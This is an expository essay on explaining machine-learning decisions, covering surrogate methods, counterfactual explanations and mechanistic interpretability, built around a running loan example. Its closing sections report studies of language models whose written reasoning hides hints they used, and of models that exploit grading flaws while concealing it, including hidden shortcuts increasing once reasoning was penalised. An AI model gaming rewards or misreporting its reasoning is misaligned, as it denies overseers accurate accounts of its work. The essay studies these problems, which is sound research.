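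*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for features that are strongly correlated, such as income before and after tax. Retraining on similar data can then produce equally good models, some of which rely more on one feature and some on the other. A ranking of the features that is faithful to each model must change between models, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the order of the two features open. The proof is four lines long and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. The result is a problem for a bank that retrains its model every month and wants its explanations to stay consistent. The bank can still explain a single trained model, which is usually what an applicant needs.

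Even with perfect methods, someone would have to choose between them. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that people ask questions in ordinary language, while most explanation software requires them or a developer to pick a technique. An applicant who wonders "what should I do now?" may pick a chart of SHAP values because it looks informative, although it does not answer that question. Vlases and Morrison suggest that a language model could match each question to a suitable technique. They have not yet tested this with users and acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how often people choose badly.

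Watson thinks part of the problem is that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product, when it should be a process in which people can ask further questions. Such questions would help with baselines in particular, because an applicant who asked "compared with whom?" would soon discover that the ranking of income and debt depends on the answer.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use surrogates to justify important decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Leblanc gives the same reason.

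Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. The argument works for such models as long as they are presented as covering every input. But a local surrogate can be exactly right within a limited domain, as the loan surrogate is when only debt changes, so the argument does not show that every applicant who receives a surrogate learns something false.

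Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and people can't trust any of them. This overstates the problem for individual decisions, since the bank can run both models on the applicant's data and see whether they agree. But the two models may agree for different reasons, which is a more serious problem.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A surrogate could then use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS did not use it. Rudin would call such a model a "summary of predictions"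 instead of an explanation.

Even when a surrogate matches a model's outputs, it can wrongly indicate that the model uses race or fail to reveal that it does. As an example of the second error, Watson describes an experiment in which researchers built a racist classifier from data on reoffending and disguised it so that both LIME and SHAP made it look fair.

Sometimes an explanation is accurate but leaves out too much. Rudin shows two maps of the same picture of a husky. One highlights the regions that a network used to classify it as a husky, and the other highlights the regions that counted as evidence for a flute. The two maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

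Rudin would instead use models that people can understand without a surrogate. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1 per cent of this information incorrectly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, but interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and make better predictions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

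This argument is strong where a simple model is available, as may well be true in lending. It is much weaker for tasks such as translation and image recognition, where, as Fleisher notes, many developers see a significant advantage in neural networks. If nobody can replace the black box, the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none, and the imperfect explanation may still be better.

### Fleisher's defence of idealised models

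Fleisher argues that an inaccurate surrogate can still give people real understanding. Fleisher reconstructs the argument against surrogates with three premises. The first two, which everyone should accept, are that surrogates compute something different from the black box and that they do not match its outputs perfectly. The third is that a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientific models often have both faults.

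The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. A more complicated equation corrects for these effects, but the simple law still helps students understand something about gases. Biologists use a model to explain why vampire bats share food. It assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. These assumptions are plainly false, but they make it easier to see how sharing can benefit each bat in the long run.

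Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and describes three benefits that distinguish them from plain mistakes. They simplify the model, show which factors make no difference, and focus attention on one pattern among many. In Fleisher's view, LIME does all three. Its linear models are simple enough to calculate by hand. It greys out most of a photograph to show that those parts had little influence. By considering only small changes, it focuses on the ones an applicant could realistically make.

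The comparison with flagging is the least convincing, because an idealisation works as a flag only if the recipient recognises it as false. Physicists who treat the attraction between molecules as zero know that it isn't. But if LIME were limited to one feature and reported only debt, the applicant couldn't tell whether the bank ignores income or LIME left it out to keep the explanation short.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates with scientific models, but they conclude that most surrogates are poor explanations for the public. Fleisher cites their paper and thinks they are mistaken about how models provide understanding. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can explain if recipients understand their limits, and Fleisher's examples are all models whose limits their users know. Fleisher even says that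 the gas law is useful partly because its users know its limits. They disagree mostly about how often the recipients of surrogates know the limits of what they are given.

The evidence currently favours Mittelstadt and colleagues. Fleisher says we should judge surrogates as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases, and admits that many may fail because methods disagree and people can fool them. Watson found almost no attempt in popular methods to measure their error rates. Bilodeau and colleagues tested two of the most popular methods on the kind of prediction an applicant would want to make, and the methods did little better than chance. These results are compatible with Fleisher's claim, which is only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle. But a bank can't defend a particular explanation by pointing out that a different idealised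 model would have been a good explanation.

The bank could make the linear surrogate a good explanation for the refused applicant by adding one sentence: "These figures hold if you change either your income or your debt, but not both." The applicant would know where the surrogate works, and everything they learned from it would be true. With a real black box, the bank would have to test many cases before it could honestly write such a sentence.

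## Contrastive explanations: what would have changed the decision

A surrogate can mislead people who do not know where it stops working. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem with explanations that compare the decision with an alternative that did not happen. For example, a bank could tell an applicant, "With a debt of 2,500 euros instead of 4,000, you would have had the loan." This statement is exactly true of the bank's formula, so the applicant does not need to know the limits of an approximation.

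Mittelstadt and colleagues base their case largely on Miller's review of more than 250 publications, from which they take three traits of everyday explanations. These explanations are contrastive (they compare what happened with something else), selective (they mention only a few causes) and social (they are part of an exchange between people).

### How people explain things to one another

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

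According to Peter Lipton, a contrastive explanation should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This can make explanations much shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". Flies also have six legs, so explaining why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly" requires a different feature, such as the number of eyes.

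Experiments support this. In one study that Miller reviews, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on the features that distinguished one category from another. But not every question has a foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people ask contrastive questions mostly when something surprises them, and that someone who is merely curious may want to know how an event came about without an alternative in mind.

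A foil does not always narrow down the answer. Peter Lipton argued that asking why something happened rather than *not* happening amounts to asking for all its causes. The bank can only approve or refuse a loan, so when the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", both income and debt remain possible answers. Comparing the applicant with a particular person is more informative. If a neighbour with the same debt got a loan on an income of 50,000 euros, the difference is income. It would be debt if the neighbour had the same income as the applicant but owed 2,000 euros.

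Explanations are selective because even simple events have too many causes to list. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story about a fatal car accident that involves more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", people who had read that the victim took an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who had read that he left work early tended to change the time. Other studies in Miller's review found that people also favour causes that someone could have controlled. People leave out what everyone takes for granted, which is why they blame the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on faulty seals and not on the oxygen in the atmosphere.

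Selective explanations do not necessarily produce the best understanding. Miller also describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification of them. A bank that mentions only one cause should therefore expect further questions.

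The social trait means that explainers adapt to what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to choose causes they thought the listener did not know.

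Saying too much can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. People made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant facts about the student, apparently because they assumed that those facts mattered. If a bank sent an applicant everything in their file, the applicant might similarly underestimate the importance of debt.

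Miller lists a fourth finding, that people prefer causes to statistics, which Mittelstadt and colleagues do not include among their traits. A student who asks why they scored 50 per cent on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. Similarly, "most applicants like you are refused" is a poor explanation of a refusal.

### Whether contrast needs a theory of its own

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive. He adds that even if they were, traditional theories of explanation could account for them. One way is to treat "why this rather than that?" as two ordinary questions, why this happened and why that did not.

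Hempel and Oppenheim's theory can answer both questions about the neighbour who earns 50,000 euros and owes 4,000. The bank refused the applicant because 40 × 6 is 240, and approved the neighbour because 50 × 6 is 300. These two deductions contain all the information needed to explain the difference, but they also include the fact that both people owe 4,000 euros, which does not explain why the bank treated them differently.

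So contrast is useful for deciding which part of a correct explanation to give someone, even if Ruben is right that it adds nothing to what makes an explanation correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not try to settle the philosophical debate. They are interested in contrastive explanations partly because explaining one case is easier than explaining a whole model.

To turn the idea into a method, we need to connect alternative outcomes with alternative causes. *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) does this with the example of a friend who bought a house. To explain why she bought it rather than not, we cite a circumstance that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, such as her having the money. Unlike the friend's decision, a bank's model can be rerun with different inputs.

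### Computing a counterfactual explanation

Before writing *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed a way to give contrastive explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave a certain output because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given another output if only those values had been different. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is denied a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

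A contrastive explanation is about the model and may reveal nothing about the world. For example, someone may trust a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, although it has nothing to do with whether the person is trustworthy.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The terms are:

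- **x** is the applicant's real data, an income of 40 and a debt of 4.
- **x′** is the altered data.
- **f** is the bank's trained model, so f(x′) is the score for the altered data.
- **y′** is the output the applicant wanted, a score of 300.
- **d** is the distance between the real and altered data.
- **λ** determines how much it matters if the altered data miss the target.

The squared term pushes the score of x′ towards 300, and the distance term keeps x′ close to the real applicant. The search is similar to training, but it adjusts the applicant's data instead of the model's parameters. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then increases λ and repeats this until the score is close enough to 300.

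Suppose the program can change only the applicant's debt and measures distance in thousands of euros. If λ is 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best answer is a debt of about 2.81, which gives 287.5 points. If λ is 0.01, the best answer is about 2.53, which gives 298.75 points. As λ increases further, the debt approaches 2.5 and the score approaches 300. The bank should check the final answer before sending it, since even 299.9 points would mean another refusal.

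The program uses the bank's own model at every step, so it doesn't need an approximating model. LIME fits a second model to its altered copies of the input, whereas here one of the altered copies is itself the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that such alternative cases can be computed exactly, so there is much less reason to worry about how good an approximation is or where it holds.

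The applicant doesn't need to see inside the model, but the bank must be able to run it. The search is much faster if the program can calculate how small changes in each input affect the output, as it can for neural networks.

Wachter and colleagues suggest using explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand". They still consider interpretability important, but deny that an explanation must make the model's internal logic understandable. This departs somewhat from the view that explanations are a means to interpretability. An applicant who learns that they would have been accepted with a debt of 2,500 euros understands the refusal a little better and may know what to do next, but still hardly understands the model.

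### How the measure of distance decides the answer

Either an income of 50 with the same debt or a debt of 2.5 with the same income would give exactly 300 points. The program selects whichever is nearer to the applicant's real data, which depends on how it compares a change in income with a change in debt.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input usually varies, then adding up the results:

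d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs k. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose five earlier applicants had incomes of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90. The median is 50, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 40. The median of these distances is 10, so the program divides changes in income by 10. If the same people had debts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, it would divide changes in debt by 1. If their debts were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9, it would divide changes in debt by 2.

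| Debts of earlier applicants | Distance to an income of 50 | Distance to a debt of 2.5 | What the bank tells the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5 | An income of 50,000 euros would have been enough |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 | A debt of 2,500 euros would have been enough |

No combination of the two changes is nearer in either case. Two banks with the same formula could therefore give the same applicant different explanations, both true, only because their customers differ. But neither calculation takes into account what the applicant can do, and most people would find it easier to pay off 1,500 euros than to earn an extra 10,000 a year.

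If the program squared the changes before adding them, it would recommend some change in both income and debt. With changes in income divided by 10 and changes in debt by 1, the nearest answer would be an income of about 46,400 euros and a debt of about 3,530 euros. Wachter and colleagues prefer not to square the changes because, without squaring, the search tends to alter only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to explain.

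They tested several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they calculated which changes to these inputs would have led to an average prediction. When they used squared changes without adjusting for how much each input varied, the program barely changed the exam scores but made large changes to earlier grades. It gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4 and another −1.6, both impossible. With the measure in the formula above, the program left the grade-point averages as they were and changed the exam scores instead, raising that of the first of these two students from 18.3 to 34.9.

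### What a true counterfactual can leave out

The law school experiment shows that a search can find data that no real person could have. The data recorded race as either 0 or 1, but the program initially suggested values such as 0.3. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the nearer result.

Realistic counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. Other researchers had already used almost the same method to fool image classifiers, by finding the smallest change to a picture that makes a network label it as something else. People often can't see the change, yet the altered picture does not resemble anything a camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers need better ways to describe what real images are like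 before counterfactuals can reliably explain image classifiers.

Changes to several inputs can also be possible separately but unrealistic together. In another experiment, a network estimated women's risk of diabetes from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The explanations named, for example, the insulin level that would have given a risk score of 0.51. The method ignores how changing one input might affect the others. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without them, for instance to check their data for mistakes. This is a good defence for checking data, since a clerk can mistype one number and get the rest right, but it is weaker for advice, since an applicant who tries to earn more may have to borrow money for training first.

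A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals. In the loan model, any income and debt for which income × (10 − debt) is at least 300 would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which a program can find by starting its search from different random points. This helps if the nearest counterfactual involves something the person can't change, such as their age. It also brings back the problem of selection, because someone must decide which counterfactuals to include and how many.

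Mittelstadt and colleagues consider relevance the most pressing concern, because each counterfactual describes only one alternative case. An applicant who suspects the bank counted an old missed payment against them learns nothing about this from being told that an income of 50,000 euros would have been enough.

The applicant can't even conclude that the bank ignores debt. In the law school results, the program said that both black students would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. It never suggested changing race for the three white students. A white student who saw only their own explanation might have thought that the network ignored race, but the same network made all five predictions and gave black students lower predictions. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual can be evidence that an input affected a decision, but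 the absence of an input from a counterfactual is not evidence that the input had no effect.

### Selecting explanations to discourage a challenge

If many true explanations are available, an explainer can choose the one that suits them best. Suppose a clerk entered the applicant's debt as 4,000 euros instead of 2,000. With the correct figure, the score would have been 40 × 8 = 320 and the bank would have approved the loan. If the bank writes only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough, the applicant has no reason to check the debt, whereas an explanation that gives 2,500 as a low enough debt will probably lead the applicant to notice the mistake at once.

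This is one form of the manipulation that Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about. A malicious explainer might also give a rational-sounding reason for an unjustifiable decision, or name an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. They think the risk is greatest when the explanation is meant to create trust or understanding.

This kind of manipulation is hard to detect because a choice that helps with one purpose can be harmful for another. A law school that wants to give useful advice might reasonably tell its program never to change a student's race, since students can't act on that. The program would then look for an exam score that would have changed the prediction on its own. But this setting would also hide evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. The better explanation depends on whether the student wants to improve their chances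 or challenge the prediction.

Miller writes that if the aim is to create trust, convincing people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving them its true cause. Miller adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it gets people to act in a positive way. On the means-end view, such an explanation fails whenever it leaves the person with a false belief about the decision. Letting the bank judge which actions are positive is also risky, since it may prefer that applicants don't complain.

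A bank could limit manipulation by choosing its measure of distance before it sees any applications and publishing it. But it could still choose a measure that usually draws attention away from mistakes. A better safeguard is to let applicants choose some of the questions.

### Explanation as dialogue and argument

Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be part of a dialogue in which people can ask further questions and dispute the answers. They draw on work by Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, who found that people often use explanations to defend claims. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation for someone who knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot for someone who doubts it. Similarly, when a bank says it refused a loan because of a debt of 4,000 euros, it is also claiming that the applicant owes 4,000 euros, and the applicant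 should be able to reply that this is wrong.

They also cite the philosopher Douglas Walton, who thinks that explainers should give arguments for their claims. In a later version of Walton's theory, which Miller describes, the explainer ends the conversation by asking new questions to test whether the other person has understood.

This would be a demanding test for counterfactual explanations. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 50,000 euros or a debt of 2,500 euros would have been enough, then asks whether making half of each change would also have been enough. It would, since an income of 45,000 euros and a debt of 3,250 euros give 303.75 points. The applicant can't work this out from the two examples, though they could ask about it in a dialogue.

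Miller describes an early interactive program for giving explanations, called EDGE, which planned its explanations step by step, allowed interruptions and tracked what the user seemed to know. Its developer, Alison Cawsey, tested it only informally on a few people. Miller suspects that interest in dialogue declined because researchers moved to machine learning from programs with explicit rules, which are well suited to dialogue.

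*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes another rule-based system, which explains the choices of a program that schedules hospital nurses. The design of its explanations follows Miller's review. The scheduling program tries to satisfy 20 policies and receives penalty points for violating them. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift that needs three nurses and has one adds 7. When a user asks about one of the program's choices, the explanation software works out what would have happened otherwise and checks for violations. It can then explain, for example, that the program made the choice because the alternative would have left a shift understaffed.

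This covers a good part of what Mittelstadt and colleagues ask for. The user chooses the question, the answer is contrastive, and the penalties help the software select what to mention. But this is much easier for explicit policies than for a neural network, which has no list of rules to violate. The penalties also reflect the programmers' judgement, and an explanation that cites them doesn't show whether they are right. A nurse who thinks a preference should count for more than 3 points still needs to argue with the hospital.

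Other recent work is less developed. *GFGE* accommodates counterfactual and argument-based methods, and treats whether the recipient understands as a question researchers must answer by observation. But it is a framework for describing explanations, not a system that holds conversations. Vlases and Morrison propose a language model for choosing explanation techniques, which could make dialogue more natural but has not been tested with users.

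A program could handle much of a dialogue about the loan formula. It could rerun the formula to answer any question about a different income or debt, or to recalculate the score if the applicant corrected a mistake. But if the applicant asked why the bank never lends to anyone who owes 10,000 euros, however much they earn, someone at the bank would have to answer, because the applicant would be asking the bank to defend its rule.

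## Explaining language models: internal mechanisms and the model's own account

A program can hold a conversation about the loan formula because the formula is short. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are far too large to explain this way. Users can still ask a model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply. Almost anyone can understand the reply, but it may have little to do with what the model computed. Researchers can also study the model's internal parts. Their explanations are more likely to be faithful, but few people can understand them.

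### Features, circuits and interventions

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines "mechanistic interpretability" as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In this term, "interpretability" means an activity that produces explanations, whereas in the means-end view it means the understanding that results from them.

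A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. During this calculation, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A feature is a property that the network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Ideally, each neuron would encode one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things because a network has a limited number of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns of activity across many neurons. A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform a task.

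Researchers can observe activations or intervene on them. Suppose a lender trains a small network that reproduces the loan formula exactly. For the refused applicant, whose income is 40 and debt is 4, an analyst sees two activations, 400 and 160, and a final score of 240. The analyst guesses that 400 is ten times the income, 160 is the income times the debt, and the network subtracts the second from the first.

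The guess fits the numbers, but the network might not use the 160. To find out, the analyst replaces the 160 with 100 and changes nothing else. If the guess is right, the score will rise to 300 and the network will approve the loan. If the score stays at 240, the guess is wrong.

### How one model found the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have reached the same answer by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by identifying the state first and then its capital.

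Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features that are usually inactive. They labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it, then traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that made "Austin" more probable.

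The second network is a surrogate, so it could reach the same answer by a different route from the original. The researchers therefore tested the circuit on the original model by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, without changing the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be very surprising if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. However, they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the two-step route is not the whole explanation.

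Anthropic's researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in these cases, the explanations leave out part of the computation, including how the model determines which earlier words are relevant to the next one. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, it took a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka similarly conclude that most studies across the field address fragments of the goal and do not together provide a holistic understanding of a network.

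If a bank used a language model to assess loans, the model's assessment might run to several pages, and an explanation of this kind would cover one word of it at best.

### What a feature stands for

Mechanistic explanations make claims about what happens inside the model, so they raise philosophical questions that LIME and SHAP mostly avoid. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for what the pattern represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the Dallas case, the vehicle is a pattern of activity and the content is supposed to be Texas.

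Researchers can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. The pattern they labelled "Texas" could, for all its label shows, represent the state, the word "Texas" or the American South. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern correlates with the property well enough for someone to detect the property from it.
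- **Use:** the model performs its task worse if someone removes the information.
- **Misrepresentation:** someone can insert the pattern where the property is absent and predictably cause the model to make a mistake.

The swap with California is good evidence for the last condition, because the model gave an answer that would have been right only for a city in California, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

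The condition about use would matter to an auditor who suspects a lender of discriminating by postcode. If income and postcode are correlated, the auditor may be able to work out an applicant's postcode from the network's activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses postcodes to make decisions. To test that, the auditor would have to remove the postcode information from the activations and see whether any decisions changed.

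Williams and colleagues describe a similar dispute about whether language models have beliefs. Some researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement in its input was true, and took this as evidence of what the model believed. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying this information counts as a belief only if it drives appropriate behaviour. They also found that the detection methods did not generalise well. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and altered the activations to test whether they affected the model's output.

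### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term explanatory faithfulness for how well an explanation matches a model's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. For each layer i, the explanation implies an intermediate value sᵢ, and the model has an actual activation xᵢ. The explanation is faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that each sᵢ is close to the corresponding xᵢ.

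An explanation can match all of a network's outputs and still not be explanatorily faithful. For the lender's small network, "Subtract the debt from 10, then multiply by the income" gives the right score for every applicant. But it implies an intermediate value of 6 for the refused applicant, while the network's actual intermediate values are 400 and 160.

The mismatch matters to an engineer who wants to raise the debt ceiling from 10 to 12, though not to the applicant. The network never subtracts the debt from 10, so the engineer can't edit that step and must instead make the network multiply income by 12 rather than 10.

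Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real parts of the model, to trace the causes without gaps, and to be falsifiable. The requirement about real parts excludes the deliberate falsehoods that Fleisher defends, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that these can provide useful rules of thumb. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of "Austin" is clearly falsifiable, since the model could have gone on answering "Austin" after the swap. Whether it traces the causes without gaps is less clear.

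Williams and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that every network has one true division into parts. The sparse autoencoder, a common method of finding features, finds more or fewer of them depending on the researchers' settings, so one feature may split into several narrower ones. Many researchers see this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies the cells in them, and neither has the only correct description. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

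This seems right about the level of detail, but whether a description is faithful does not depend on the researcher's purpose. "The network weighs income against debt" and "the network subtracts 160 from 400" can both be true of the small network, so researchers can choose how finely to describe it according to their purpose. "The network multiplies 40 by 6" is false at any level of detail, even if it is useful for predicting scores.

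Ayonrinde and Jaburi may accept this, since they also hold that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do. They quote the maxim that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to it. They add that the tools have built-in assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is designed on the assumption that features are rarely active and that a network's activity is a simple sum of them. If a network stores some information differently, the tool may miss it.

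Explanatory faithfulness does not guarantee that anyone will understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases, and think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if the conjecture is false. The Dallas circuit supports the conjecture for one short prompt. But a network could solve a problem in a systematic way that no human could understand, and then even a flawless mechanistic explanation would not make the network interpretable.

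The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who receives it. Williams and colleagues distinguish between explaining AI to non-specialists and explaining it to theorists, who test hypotheses and refine them over many experiments. They class mechanistic interpretability as work for theorists. A diagram of several dozen features can therefore be a good explanation for the researchers who drew it but useless to someone whose loan application the model rejected.

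### When a model explains its own answer

A person refused a loan would be more likely to ask the model why. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had got its answer. The trace showed that one group of features estimated the size of the sum. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, as it always is when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they produced 95. But the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

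The reply clearly describes the method of addition taught in schools, which leads to the right answer, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums. If so, nothing in its training forced the explanation to match the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this problem in systems with one component for decisions and another for explanations, but here it occurs within a single model.

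Even an accurate reply might not be based on anything inside the model. Williams and colleagues point out that early studies of "introspection" in language models measured only whether the models' statements about themselves were accurate. A model can get these right because its training data include a lot about similar models. Similarly, a bank clerk who has never seen the loan formula could correctly tell an applicant that debt counts against them.

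In a stricter test, Binder and colleagues asked whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If it can, it must have some information about itself that its outputs do not provide. In later work at Anthropic, Lindsey inserted patterns into a model's activations and tested whether the model could report them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald concluded that the results show that the model can detect that something has changed, but not that it has direct access to what the inserted pattern is about.

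An applicant needs to know what affected the model's assessment. The explanation "Something unusual affected my assessment of you" could be completely faithful, but the applicant would still not know whether to pay off debt or look for a better job.

### How often written reasoning leaves out the real reason

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more plausibly faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But the model can also be influenced by factors that the text leaves out.

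Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one of six types of hint pointing to a particular answer. One type was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was hidden in data attached to the question.

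The researchers considered only cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, since the hint had almost certainly caused the change. They then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain why the hint was left out.

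In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The design makes omissions easy to identify, because the researchers know what changed between the two versions of the question. It also limits what the omissions show, because using a hint takes no complicated thought and a model can do it without writing anything about it. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain more of the real computation. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

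Suppose a bank's language model recommends rejecting a loan application, and its reasoning discusses income and debt at length. The file also contains a note saying that a senior manager dislikes the applicant. When an analyst deletes the note and runs the model again, it recommends approval. Every sentence about income and debt may have been true, but the explanation left out the note that changed the recommendation.

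### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Trying to fix this by training models to write better reasoning can go wrong, as it did in a small training run at Google that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the description of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Taking a shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

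During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

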